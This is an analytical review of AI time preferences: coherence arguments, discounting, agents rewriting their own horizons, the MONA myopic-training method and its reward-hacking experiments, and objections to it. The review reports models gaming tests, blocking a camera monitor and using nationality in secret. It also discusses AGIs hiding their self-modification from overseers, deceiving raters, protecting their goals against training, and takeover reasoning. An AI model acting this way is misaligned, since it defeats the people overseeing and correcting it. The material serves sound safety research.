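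Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that coherence rules out no behaviour but thinks it can make some behaviour more likely. Whether an agent is coherent depends on its internal workings as well as its behaviour. For example, two couples might be sitting in parked cars, one because they are happy to sit and talk, and the other because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The second couple will probably drive off once they settle the argument. Likewise, an agent that pays to postpone a prize because it values the prize has an incoherence to correct, unlike an agent that enjoys paying fees.

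Grace describes the result as a pressure toward coherence. An agent may reform its own preferences, its makers may reform them, or more coherent competitors may replace it. According to AI Impacts, an agent will reform itself only if it can detect the incoherence, the likely losses are large enough to matter, the prospect of loss motivates it to become coherent, and it can change its preferences. Any of these conditions may fail. Grace notes that humans have remained incoherent in some respects for hundreds of thousands of years, so the pressure can be weak. It is also unclear what distinguishes a preference in a machine from a tendency to behave in a certain way.

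An agent with a fixed deadline resembles a creature in one of Grace's examples, which will trade fifteen blue balls for a red ball on Tuesdays and ten on other days. The creature's preferences are odd but not incoherent, and they give it no reason to change. Its owner may have a reason to change it, though. If you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball and your AI buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of you together have wasted money. An owner who cares about next month has the same complaint about an AI that cares about nothing after Friday. So there may be pressure to lengthen a deadline, but it comes from a disagreement between the AI and its owner, not from a conflict within the AI like that of the naive moving-window agent.

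### Whether exploitation forces agents to maximise

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects to an earlier step in coherence arguments, denying that the theorems they need exist. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem connects four axioms with expected utility but does not involve exploitation. To show that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid exploitation, one needs a separate money pump for each axiom, and each relies on assumptions about how the agent chooses.

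Thornley's main target is completeness. Suppose an agent has no settled exchange rate between money today and money next year, and holds a voucher for $100 next year. It has no preference between the voucher and $60 today, or between $60 today and $99 next year, so it may swap twice and end up with $99 when it could have kept $100. (It isn't indifferent, because then the extra dollar would have settled at least one of the comparisons.) The agent can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After swapping the voucher for $60, it would then refuse the $99. Thornley shows that an agent can follow this rule without acting against a preference, as long as its strict preferences are transitive and it foresees both the offers and its own choices.

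Johan Gustafsson, a philosopher who has built money pumps for several of the axioms, holds that a rational choice cannot depend on options that are no longer available. Thornley replies that rationality may require this, but there is little reason to expect an AI to comply when ignoring the requirement is safer. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to model an AI's behaviour. This view has some merit, because an agent that remembers what it has refused will come to act, in the cases it has met, as if it had fixed an exchange rate.

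Thornley's rule does not help the naive two-step agent. On day 2, the agent has turned down 1/2 and is about to turn down 2/3. It expects to take 3/4 tomorrow, which would leave 5/8 after two fees, more than it could have had on day 1 or day 2. On each later day it again expects to gain by waiting until the next, so it never believes it is breaking the rule.

Bales finds a different gap, in the case for the continuity axiom. No one has produced a money pump that exploits agents who violate it. The closest example involves an agent that will pay a penny to avoid any risk of some bad outcome, however small. Paying may be foolish, but it isn't a guaranteed loss, because the agent gets a little safety for its penny. The same is true of the agent that puts today's reward first and uses tomorrow's only to break ties. It will sacrifice a reward of 1,000 tomorrow to avoid the slightest risk to a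 reward of 1 today, but no one has shown that a trader could turn this into a certain loss.

It also isn't obvious that a capable AI would put avoiding exploitation above all else. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences, yet they survive in a competitive economy. Bales argues that immunity is worth less than it seems, because a weakness can be exploited only by someone who knows about it and is able to use it, and anyone determined to cheat an AI can lie to it instead. Full consistency also takes a great deal of computation, which might do more good elsewhere, for instance in teaching the system about financial markets. Bales expects only that development will push AIs towards behaving like expected-utility maximisers, mainly in situations that they meet often and that carry a serious risk of exploitation.

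The shortage of exploiters is less reassuring for an agent with a moving window, because the rising prize doesn't require a trader. If a forest gained value every year and cost something to maintain, a naive agent would pay for the upkeep and never cut the timber. The agent's developers would probably notice that it never delivered anything. Developers would have less reason to notice that a one-step agent neglects the future if they judged it one step at a time.

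### Exponential discounting as a rule of reason

Many economists hold that anyone who discounts the future should do so exponentially, at a constant rate. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* (2023) traces how this view arose. Samuelson chose a constant rate for simplicity and did not want the model to influence ethical judgments about policy. Frank Ramsey, who also helped to invent the model, thought any discounting ethically indefensible. Exponential discounting became a standard of rationality after Strotz, because other discount curves can lead people to reverse their preferences and so expose them to exploitation. That reasoning applies only when discounting is measured from the agent's present, which moves forward with time, so it doesn't count against a fixed deadline.

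Exponential discounting is usually derived from stationarity, the axiom that the ranking of two dated rewards depends only on their sizes and the gap between them. Many people violate it. For example, they would take $20 now over $50 in three weeks, but would wait for the $50 if both payments were three years later. They hold both preferences at the same time, so no preference has reversed. If they still want to wait after the three years have passed, a trader can't exploit these preferences.

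*A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* therefore looks for a better foundation in the old idea that a rational person is neutral about when good things happen. It separates two versions of this idea. Under the first, a person's ranking of dated rewards should not change merely because the present has moved, which rules out the reversals of a moving window. Under the second, the calendar date should not matter in itself, which counts against a fixed deadline. Anyone who accepts both must discount exponentially, though any discount rate is allowed, including zero.

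Both versions are open to doubt. People reasonably care about dates, as with Strotz's birthday champagne. The philosopher Katie Steele replies that birthday champagne can be treated as a different good from other champagne, so that the date affects its utility and not the discount curve. But the same reply would permit a deadline, since an agent can have a taste for things that happen before Friday. A reversal may also reflect a change in taste, which need not be a failure of reason. And if someone discounts by 5% at every step except one, and by 4.99% at that one, a trader could exploit the difference in principle, but the person is unlikely to meet a trader who would.

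In *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, Callender (2018) uses a ban on arbitrary distinctions and an argument about dominated choices to build what he considers the best case for the exponential rule. He then rejects that case and holds that other ways of discounting are often rational. Greene, in *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, agrees that if discounting is permissible at all, non-exponential discounting is too, but thinks the right rate is zero. People often defend discounting by saying that less of you will be around later to enjoy things. Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, argues that the standard version of this defence supports only a form of discounting that others can exploit.

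If Greene is right, every short horizon is irrational, and so is a geometric agent with γ below 1. A coherence argument could not establish this, because such arguments only compare an agent's preferences with one another, and an agent that cares about very little can still have consistent preferences. To call that agent irrational for caring about too little, one must reject the view, usually credited to David Hume, that preferences are irrational only in combination.

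### Verdicts on the three agents

| Agent | Preferences at one moment | Plans over time | Goals as a way of predicting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline | Coherent | Coherent | Coherent until the deadline |
| Moving window of two or more steps | Coherent | Incoherent | Coherent if the observer includes the window |
| One-step window | Coherent | Coherent except in ties | Coherent if actions pay off within the step |

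The only qualification for the fixed deadline, shown in the last column, is that all the agent's options are equally good once the deadline has passed. Its goal then no longer helps predict what it will do.

Only the moving-window agent has a real defect, which is in its plans. An observer can still predict the agent, but only by attributing the right goal to it. Someone who knows about the naive two-step agent's window, and about its false belief that it will act tomorrow, will predict every payment correctly, while someone who thinks it just wants the prize will wrongly expect it to take the prize one day.

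The one-step agent has coherent goals in nearly every sense, provided it breaks ties sensibly. It would also sell tomorrow's wage for a penny. Coherence does not prevent this sale, because none of the agent's preferences at any one moment conflict with it.

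## Whether a short-horizon agent would rewrite its own horizon

People who keep breaking their resolutions can't edit the preferences responsible, but an AI might be able to edit its own. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that any agent that is part of the environment it acts on, and has versatile enough actuators, could in principle change its own source code. They ask whether it would want to. If short-horizon agents do want to, designers can't rely on a short horizon for safety, because the agents will remove it.

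The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AIs would try to preserve their utility functions, because an agent whose goals change will usually do less for the goals it has now. This assumes that the agent judges a change by its present utility function. If it used its future utility function instead, it could do best by giving itself a trivially easy goal or by putting enormous weights on certain rewards. The agents discussed here judge every change by their present weights.

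### Sixteen on Tuesday or thirty on Wednesday

Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) argue in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* that theorists of artificial general intelligence (AGI) who borrow economists' exponential discounting have unwittingly made the mistake of assuming that a rational AGI would be time-consistent. Economists' definition of rationality doesn't require this, because an agent can have orderly preferences at every moment and still disagree with its later selves. Miller and Yampolskiy expect that a utility function that emerged unpredictably from an AGI's code would almost certainly be time-inconsistent, because most discount functions are. This argument is weak because counting the possible functions doesn't show which ones a given process tends to produce. But an AGI might also become time-inconsistent by copying its preferences from humans, who often are.

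Their example is an agent that gives a reward t days away a weight of 1/(1 + t). On Monday it learns that on Tuesday it will have to choose between 16 that day and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday it hopes to wait for the 30, and on Tuesday it takes the 16. To prevent this, the agent can rewrite its weights on Monday as

1/(1 + t + m),

where m is the number of days since the rewrite.

| When the agent compares them | 16 on Tuesday | 30 on Wednesday | Preference |
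|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 16 × 1/2 = 8 | 30 × 1/3 = 10 | Wait |
| Tuesday, without the rewrite | 16 × 1 = 16 | 30 × 1/2 = 15 | Take the 16 |
| Tuesday, with the rewrite | 16 × 1/2 = 8 | 30 × 1/3 = 10 | Wait |

The distance from Monday to any given date, t + m, never changes. The agent therefore always uses Monday's weights, which makes it time-consistent by Lattimore and Hutter's theorem.

By Monday's weights the rewrite is worth 2, so the agent would give up as much as 2 to make it. Tuesday is too late, because a rewrite then would preserve Tuesday's weights and the agent would take the 16. A naive agent would give up nothing for the rewrite, since it expects its later self to wait anyway. The rewrite therefore appeals only to an agent that predicts it would otherwise take the 16.

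It also makes this agent more patient. Without the rewrite, the agent always counts tomorrow at half of today. Ninety-nine days after the rewrite, it counts tomorrow at 100/101 of today, because on that Monday it saw almost no difference between two days so far off. Monday's self did not want to be patient itself, but it wanted its successors to be. (The curve has a technical flaw. The weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on add up to infinity, so every steady stream of rewards has the same infinite value. A slightly steeper curve would avoid this.)

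Omohundro allowed that an AI might change its utility function to influence other agents. If others could see that it had come to intrinsically dislike giving in to blackmail, they would have less reason to threaten it. Miller and Yampolskiy extend the point to an agent's later selves, which are in some sense other agents. They add that an agent cannot be content for its later self to choose differently, because then its utility function would not really be its utility function.

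This last step is open to doubt. In an online exchange about whether advanced AIs would protect their goals, Rhys Southan questioned whether having a goal for its own sake is a reason to keep it. Southan found it plausible that some AIs will have preferences that lead them to protect their goals, but argued against the view that instrumental reasoning alone would lead them to do so. Monday's agent has a reason to influence Tuesday's choice because its utility function already covers Wednesday. If it cared only about Monday, it would have no such reason.

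### Six reasons not to make the change

Miller and Yampolskiy give six reasons why an agent might leave its preferences alone, at least for a while. The simplest is that its makers may have prevented it from changing its preferences, perhaps because they believed they had given it the right goals.

A short-horizon agent may also not want to rewrite its horizon. It might dislike modifying itself, or the change might make it lose something else it values. Miller and Yampolskiy compare it to a person who most wants to marry someone extremely charitable, but dislikes how such people often put strangers before their families. The person could remove the dislike, but might refuse to become someone who doesn't mind being neglected by a spouse. The comparison is imperfect, because the person has two conflicting desires at once, while the agent's conflict is between what it wants on Monday and what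 it wants on Tuesday.

A third reason is that the agent may have other ways to control its later self. It could take away that self's resources, lower its intelligence or restrict its information. The weakened self would know what its predecessor wanted and that its predecessor made better decisions, so it might follow the old plan. This works only if the earlier self can foresee most of the situations that will arise, and a less intelligent agent may make serious mistakes.

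Credit is a gentler method. Miller and Yampolskiy note that an agent able to borrow and lend at a fixed interest rate will discount money exponentially. On Tuesday, their agent could choose the 30 and borrow against it. If the interest rate were below 87.5% a day, it would have more than 16 to spend immediately. Tuesday's self would then make the choice Monday's self wanted, although the two might still disagree about when to spend the money.

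Two of the reasons concern timing. An AGI still under human control might hide its ability to change its own preferences until it is strong enough not to need to. An AGI that emerged from a very rapid increase in intelligence might have more urgent things to do. Because the universe is expanding, every nanosecond's delay in setting out to collect resources puts some permanently out of reach. But the weights hardly change in a few nanoseconds, so this AGI could rewrite its preferences a little later and lose almost nothing.

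The sixth reason is that the rewritten formula depends on how much time has passed, and under relativity that can differ between observers if one of them travels very fast or spends time near a black hole. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent makes the rewrite using years instead of days, then copies itself and sends the copy on a round trip at 87% of the speed of light. When the copy returns, ten years have passed at home and about five on board. The agent at home values next year at 11/12 of this year, and the copy values it at 6/7. If someone offers each of them 100 now or 110 in a year, the agent at home waits and the copy takes the 100.

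Miller and Yampolskiy also imagine a later self, only partly bound by its predecessor's wishes, that travels at high speed to change how much time has passed for it. The predecessor would have to plan for that. Relativity makes the rewrite harder but not impossible, because an agent could specify a particular clock on Earth and correct for its own travels, as navigation satellites do. Geometric discounters would not have the copy's problem, because they weigh next year against this year the same way at every age. Miller and Yampolskiy urge programmers who can choose an AGI's utility function to choose a time-consistent one.

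### A window becomes a deadline

With a moving window, by contrast, an agent can gain by rewriting its horizon. In the growing-prize example, the sophisticated two-step agent at step 1 most wants the prize of 2/3 available at step 2. But its next self will also care about step 3 and may prefer to wait. If the first self can delete the next self's concern for step 3, the next self will take the prize at step 2. In the worse of the two equilibria, the first self would otherwise have settled for 1/2, so it gains 1/6 by the rewrite. With a window of H steps, the rewrite guarantees H/(H + 1), which the agent could otherwise get only in its best equilibrium.

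The agent has replaced "now" in its time weights with a fixed date. Before the rewrite, it always cared about the next H steps, but now it cares only about what happens before a deadline H steps after the rewrite. This doesn't make it more far-sighted, because the first self never cared about anything beyond that deadline, and its successors now care about less of the future than they otherwise would have. Miller and Yampolskiy's agent became more patient because its discount curve is nearly flat at long distances, whereas a window gives those distances no weight.

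Some agents that froze their time preferences would become more patient and later stop caring about anything. Suppose an agent gives full weight to the coming year, half weight to each of the 99 years after that, and no weight to anything later. If it fixes these weights to calendar years at the start of 2030, it will still favour 2030 over later years. From 2031 it will weigh every year up to 2129 equally, and in 2130 it will have no preferences left.

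After the deadline, the agent values all its options equally, so what it does depends on how its program breaks ties. It might halt, act at random or carry on with whatever it was doing. Carrying on could be dangerous if it was running a power station. But it would have no reason to resist anyone who switched it off or gave it a new goal.

The self that makes the rewrite could freeze the weights permanently, or it could suspend the moving window until the deadline and then let it start again. It has no reason to prefer either option, because it needs to control only the choices that affect its own window. In the two-step example, it must stop the second self from caring about step 3, but it is indifferent to what the third self cares about. If the window restarts, the third self would begin with a new two-step window and restrict the fourth self in the same way, so the agent would operate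 in blocks of two steps.

Both edits are equally good by the first self's weights, so if one takes less effort, the agent will choose it. Which one takes less effort may depend on a trivial detail, such as how the agent's code stores the window. A designer who knows only the window's length therefore can't tell whether the agent will end up with no goals or with a new deadline every few steps.

A one-step agent has no motive to rewrite itself, because no later self can affect the only step it cares about. But it has no motive to protect its horizon either, so it would accept a penny today to become, from tomorrow, an agent that plans for a million years. An agent with a fixed deadline will defend its weights until the deadline, but it might build a long-lived assistant with different goals if the assistant were useful in the meantime. A short horizon can therefore lead to a long one that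 the agent never wanted, and the safeguards against this have to come from outside the agent.

### Very steep exponential discounting

A designer could avoid the conflict between selves by using extremely steep exponential discounting. Suppose an AI's only goal is to make paperclips, and the value it puts on a paperclip halves with every second of delay. It might know that a ten-minute phone call would start a scheme to take over the world and give it an astronomical number of paperclips in six months. It still wouldn't make the call, because six months is nearly 16 million half-lives and the call would take time away from making paperclips now.

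By a rough calculation, an AI with a half-life of one second would not give up even one paperclip now for a takeover of the Earth that needed more than 100 seconds. The Earth has a mass of about 6 × 10^27 grams. If taking it over were worth 10^30 paperclips, or about 2^100, the gain would shrink to the value of one paperclip after 100 half-lives. Counting all the ordinary matter in the observable universe would raise the limit only to about 190 seconds. Developers could test a prototype with a half-life this short and lengthen it as they came to trust the prototype.

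A competent AI that wants results now has no motive to become patient. Its discounting is part of what it wants, rather than a handicap it would want to remove, as a person might want to be cured of procrastination. If it can have one paperclip now or three in two seconds, it takes the one, because the three are worth only 0.75 to it. A more patient version would wait, which the present AI would count as a loss. Because the discounting is exponential, the AI also has no disagreement with its later selves to repair.

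For the same reason, it has a small motive to resist developers who want to lengthen its half-life immediately. It would hardly object to a change that took effect in an hour, which is 3,600 half-lives away. In the standard number format on most computers, the weight it gives to anything more than about 18 minutes away would round to zero.

Developers could also compensate the AI for the change. *Continually-adjusted discounted preferences* uses this kind of compensation to address a different problem, that a discount curve attached to dates may give more weight to the past than to the present. With a half-life of one second, an event a minute ago would count about 10^18 times as much as one now, so the AI might use all its resources for a tiny chance of changing the past. The paper suggests that the designers keep updating the utility function to greatly reduce the value of what is already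 past, and give the AI enough utility to make up for anything it loses by the change.

The AI could also lose its short horizon through carelessness. Suppose an agent accepts any choice whose value is within 0.01 of the best one. If its discount factor γ is 0.9 per step, it may accept a self-modification that loses it 1 unit of value, as long as the loss is at least 44 steps away. If γ is 0.5, the loss need only be seven steps away. In general, the agent will tolerate a loss of up to 0.01/γ^t at a distance of t steps. This limit grows exponentially with t, and faster the more steeply the agent discounts. So the agents with the least motive to change their horizons may also be the least careful when they edit themselves.

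A short half-life also doesn't guarantee that the AI will have only small effects. If the same actions bring it both paperclips and power, each short plan leaves it better placed for the next, and its power could grow exponentially without it ever planning to gain any. The AI is safer if it has to choose between the two, because with a half-life of one second, giving up paperclips to gain power is worthwhile only if the investment more than doubles in a second. But the exponential weight on future paperclips never reaches zero, so in theory the AI would still start a long-term scheme if it didn't have to give up anything to do so.

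Another objection is that people or competitors will eventually replace an AI that is less effective than it could be. This is a prediction about selection, like Grace's argument about pressure toward coherence, and it doesn't require the AI to want a longer horizon. It is persuasive for an AI that has to manage its own money, since an AI with a half-life of one second would borrow as much as it could, spend it immediately and go bankrupt. It is much less persuasive for an AI that translates sentences or checks invoices, because its users can judge each result within seconds and may prefer a system that doesn't plan any further ahead.

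### Whether capable agents converge on long-term concern

Some AI safety researchers hope that a capable but short-sighted AI would avoid instrumental convergence, the tendency for agents with very different goals to seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival. An AI that never gives up reward now for reward later has little reason to deceive its overseers or stop them from shutting it down.

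The opposing claim is that long-term thinking is convergent. Even an AI that cares only about the next second has to understand that a rock is solid and keeps its shape, and it can use the same understanding to predict how the rock will behave for years. The skills needed to achieve things in the short term also apply to the long term. Nobody knows how to separate thinking about the long term from caring about it, so if developers searched for programs that could think about the long term, the first thousand they found would probably care about it too. On this view, a capable short-sighted agent is possible but unnatural, and developers can't get one just by choosing a short-sighted training objective.

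The usual reply is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. If one AI could want as many paperclips as possible over the whole future, another could want them as soon as possible and prefer one now to a hundred a minute from now. Many intelligent people are short-sighted. An agent can also know that a rock will last a thousand years without caring what happens to it.

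The reply shows that such an agent could exist, which the opposing side had already granted. The convergence claim is about how often a search for capable programs would find one, which the thesis doesn't address. Evidence from trained systems bears on that question more directly than either argument does. But even if the convergence claim is right, it doesn't follow that a short-sighted agent would choose to become far-sighted, because the long-term concern would come from how developers had built the agent.

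*Myopia Mythology* takes nearly the opposite view of what is natural, arguing that far-sighted agents depend on short-sighted parts. Every agent needs a model of the world, and such a model answers each question separately and as well as it can, without regard to the answer's consequences. This makes short-sightedness look ordinary in a component, though a component that answers questions is very different from an agent that acts on the world.

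If a group of short-sighted programs reliably produces plans that succeed years later, the group must be working out distant consequences somehow. Either one of the programs is less short-sighted than it seemed, or the programs plan far ahead when they work together. In the second case, no program has rewritten its horizon, and a developer who inspected them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

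## Short-horizon training and the time preferences models show

Developers train modern AI systems, which are neural networks, on examples and rewards. Any preferences these systems have come from that training, not from a discount function that developers write in. But developers do choose how long after an action a reward can arrive and still be credited to it, from immediately to many steps later.

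In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to keep this reach short without making the system useless. Their senior author, Rohin Shah, had defended the one-step agent as rational in the exchange with Krueger. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it.

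The method deals with hacks that take several steps, where an early action sets up a later payoff. Overseers may fail to notice such a plan, because training over many steps can find strategies that no person understands. The Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. A baffling move that wins is a good move in Go, because winning is exactly what the player wants. But when the reward only approximates what people want, a baffling strategy that scores well may be exploiting the difference between the two, and the overseers may be unable to tell.

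### One step plus approval

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action at step i that maximises the expected value of

r(i) + γ·r(i+1) + γ²·r(i+2) + …

up to the end of the episode, which is one complete attempt at the task. Myopic optimisation keeps only the first term, r(i), which is the same as setting γ to zero. Training then gives the agent no reason to set anything up for later, but it also can't teach the agent to do anything that pays off later. MONA therefore adds a second term:

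r_I(i) + r_A(i).

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

For example, the diner with a one-evening horizon orders pizza again after a pizza evening, because pizza is worth 0.8 and pasta 0.7. An overseer who knows that pasta tonight makes tomorrow's pizza worth 1 instead of 0.8 could add 0.2 to pasta as approval. Pasta is then worth 0.9, and the diner orders it. The next evening, pizza is worth 1 and pasta only 0.5, even with the approval, so the diner orders pizza. The diner keeps alternating and gets the better diet while still caring only about tonight, because the overseer supplies all the foresight.

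Farquhar and colleagues work out what such an agent has reason to influence by drawing a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts in its objective. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the action affects the state it produces, each state affects the next, and each state affects a reward that counts, so the agent has an incentive to control every state and reward from step i to the end of the episode. Under MONA, only the reward and approval at step i count, and no chain through a later state leads to either. They prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control the state its action produces, the immediate reward and the approval, but nothing later.

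The theorem assumes that later events do not affect the approval. The agent still has an incentive to win approval dishonestly, for example by misleading a human rater into thinking that an action will turn out well.

The agent's performance depends on what the approval is based on. If the overseer knows how valuable each resulting state would be under an optimal policy, MONA finds an optimal policy. If the approval instead reflects how well an expert would do by taking over after each action, the agent does at least as well as the expert, and can do better than a perfect imitator of the expert, because at every step it can pick the action that leaves the expert best placed.

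### Trivial tests and a blocked camera

In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash received programming problems in plain English. For each problem, it wrote ten tests, each pairing an input with its expected output, and then wrote a program to pass them. A second, fixed model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for coverage of difficult cases. The program's reward was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 per character of code. Short-horizon training and ordinary reinforcement learning used the same rewards, but ordinary reinforcement learning also credited the test-writing step with the reward the program later earned.

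Farquhar and colleagues used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and ran each kind of training with ten random seeds. The model was already good at problems like these, so they told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They think this subtly affected what the model explored.

After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training was cheating. For a problem that required sorting a list, it wrote a program that returned its input unchanged and repeated the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order. Leaving out the sorting command saved eight characters, worth 0.016 in reward. Later in training, it began writing programs that returned a constant matching its one repeated test. It earned a high measured reward but did badly on good tests that the researchers had held back, where the MONA model did better despite earning less measured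 reward. Both models had tried the cheat during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

In another experiment, on loan applications, ordinary training produced a model that secretly used applicants' nationality in its decisions, and MONA did not.

A toy environment that allows longer plans places an agent on a 4-by-4 grid, where it can push two boxes towards a hole in the corner. The agent earns 1 for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 per step, though its designers want only one box in the hole. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera's view with a box and then putting both boxes in the hole. An episode lasts at most 50 steps, so the step penalties total at most 0.5, and putting in a second box always increases the total reward if there is time.

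The researchers varied the optimisation horizon from one step, which is MONA, to the full 50, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. They based the approval on the values of a policy that does the task as intended, and added random noise to imitate a fallible overseer. With accurate approval, the one-step agent pushed in one box, as intended. As the horizon grew, the agent became more likely to block the camera. With noisy approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but even with a lot of noise, it did well without cheating at some horizon. In a version where blocking the camera took two or three boxes, the agent began to cheat only at longer horizons.

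They also trained neural networks on this task, ten times with each method. The networks learned to block the camera under ordinary training and to behave as intended under MONA. MONA also removed the cheat from a network that always cheated at the start, so its success did not depend on the agent never finding the cheat.

Between the two extremes, the agent has a moving window of several steps, and lengthening the window does not always help. In a three-step problem that Farquhar and colleagues constructed, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 in total, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. Events beyond a longer window can also affect the agent indirectly, because they influence what it will do at its next step, which is inside the window.

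### What MONA leaves to the overseer

MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, for example, the model could have written a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. A chatbot can likewise flatter a user in a single reply. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise designers to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately, and too small to do unacceptable harm by itself. They expect single-step hacks to be easier to catch than multi-step ones, though this is a practical judgement that they have not proved.

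MONA may also reduce performance. It would probably never have found AlphaGo's surprising move, because an overseer would have had to see the move's merit in advance. Its developers did not recommend the method for the AI systems of 2025, whose hacks people could usually detect and correct. They intended it for systems too capable for people to do this reliably. Training a capable system against an imperfect monitor could make matters worse, because the system may learn to hide its hacks instead of giving them up.

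The protection also depends on keeping real outcomes out of the approval. In one variant of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model completed the task after each first action, and the approval depended on the result. The hidden use of nationality came back, even though the training was still myopic. The model had learned to write in a way that influenced the copy.

The safest way for overseers to decide whether to approve an action is to ask whether it would help them if they had to finish the task themselves, but this also restricts the agent most. Farquhar and colleagues expect that it will often be better for overseers to predict how useful the action will be to the agent, without watching what the agent does next. A prediction market might give better forecasts, but traders who noticed a hidden trick might predict a high reward, and the overseer would then unknowingly approve the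 trick. At the other extreme, an overseer could watch the whole episode and work backwards from the final reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Short-sighted training and far-sighted goals

MONA limits what training rewards, but the trained system could still have long-term goals. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a "character" might pursue hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged. Short-sighted training can also produce behaviour that stays coherent over longer spans. Language models, for example, write coherent paragraphs even though their basic training rewards them only for predicting the next piece of text.

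Richard Ngo, an AI researcher whom Farquhar and colleagues cite as a critic, doubts that myopic training is worth its drawbacks. In ordinary training, an overseer only has to recognise a good result when it arrives, but an overseer who gives approval has to know in advance which actions lead to good results. To train AlphaGo through approval, overseers would have had to understand the merits of its moves before training it to make them.

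Ngo also argues that myopic training does not in itself prevent long-term planning. Let M(s,a) be the approval for taking action a in state s. A far-sighted agent would make the same choices if its reward at each step were

M(s,a) − γ·(the highest approval available in the next state).

If the agent takes the most approved action at every later step, the approval it gains at each step cancels the amount subtracted at the step before, leaving only M(s,a), the approval for the first action. So for every myopic training scheme there is a far-sighted one that favours the same behaviour. If long-term planning helps a system score well under one, it also helps under the other.

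This is compatible with the programming experiment, in which two kinds of training used the same rewards and produced very different models. Ngo's far-sighted scheme needs different rewards, chosen to cancel the credit that would otherwise flow back to earlier steps. But the argument shows that being one-step isn't enough to make training safe. MONA's safety depends on an overseer who judges actions by reasons people can understand.

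That overseer may be open to manipulation. Xu and Hubinger's *Open Problems with Myopia* adapts Ngo's example of an AI that plans a novel full of pro-AI propaganda. An overseer who reads the propaganda may be persuaded by it and approve, but one who doesn't read it will be worse at judging the novel's effects. In Ngo's version the AI writes one paragraph at a time, but the overseer has to predict the later paragraphs to judge the first, and so is exposed to the propaganda anyway.

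Defenders of myopic training reply that small mistakes in approval are less likely than small mistakes in reward to encourage something catastrophic. A boat-racing program once learned to earn points by driving in circles, which a person judging each action would not have approved. This reply is convincing when the overseer understands the task at least as well as the AI, but much less so when the AI is supposed to find strategies its overseer could not have found.

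Short-term training might even favour long-term goals. Critics have raised this point against the view that people helped by short-term AIs could keep up with AIs that plan for years. If a system happens to acquire a goal about the distant future during training and understands its situation, it will try to do well so that training doesn't change that goal. A great many long-term goals would lead a system to do this, but few short-term goals would, apart from the goal of doing well in training. Since all these systems would try to do well, training based only on performance can't distinguish between them.

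The number of goals that would lead to good performance is weak evidence about which one training will produce, just as the number of possible discount functions was. The argument also needs an explanation of how the system came to have a long-term goal. One possibility is that developers lengthen the horizon themselves. If an AI learns to fake the results developers check after a day, they may start checking after a month. At the least, the argument shows that good performance on a short-term task does not prove that the system has a short-term goal.

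### Doubt about the time and links between episodes

A system with only short-term goals may also act as if it cared about the future. Xu and Hubinger imagine a button that gives an agent a reward of 1 in the current episode and takes away 10 in the next. An agent that cares only about the current episode should press it. In a second version, pressing the button still gives 1 but takes away 10 from every agent acting after step 1,000, and the agent doesn't know which step it is at. If it assigns probability p to being past step 1,000, its expected reward from pressing is 1 − 10p, so it will leave the button alone if p is above 10%. It does this only to protect its own reward, since it may be one of the agents that loses 10.

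An AI that can't tell whether it is in training or already deployed might reason in the same way. It could give up reward in training to gain something in deployment, because for all it knows it is deployed now. Uncertainty about the time did little harm to the agent with a deadline and the growing prize, but here it can defeat the purpose of a short horizon.

An agent facing the first button might also reason that the agents in earlier episodes think exactly as it does. If they all press, each one after the first gets 1 − 10 = −9, and if none press, each gets 0. The agent can't affect what its predecessors did, but it may treat its own choice as evidence of theirs and decide not to press. Whether it does so depends on its decision theory, which is separate from its horizon.

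Demski's *IID vs Myopia* makes a related distinction between being short-sighted and working in an environment where far-sightedness has no use. If nothing done in one episode affects another, a system gains nothing from plans that span episodes, so a far-sighted system may behave like a short-sighted one. A system can also be short-sighted when events are connected, as with a forecaster that tries to make each prediction as accurate as possible and never makes a poor prediction today to get easier questions tomorrow. The button is a useful test because it connects two episodes, which can reveal far-sightedness that would not show if the episodes were separate.

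Demski also suggests calling an objective myopic if it is time-inconsistent. This makes every moving window myopic, however long it is, but not a fixed deadline five seconds away, so the definition differs from the everyday sense of "short-sighted". Demski was not satisfied with it either, partly because it allows a forecaster to choose among self-fulfilling predictions. A forecaster that cared only about today's accuracy could predict a bank run and be right because the prediction caused it.

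### A thousand dollars now or more later

Training does not determine how far ahead a model cares, so researchers have offered models the kinds of choices that psychologists and economists offer people. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave language models a choice between $1,000 now and a sum between $500 and $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they fitted a curve to the choices to find the sum that the model valued as much as $1,000 now. A model that valued $2,000 in a year as much as $1,000 now, for instance, would give money a year away half the weight of money now.

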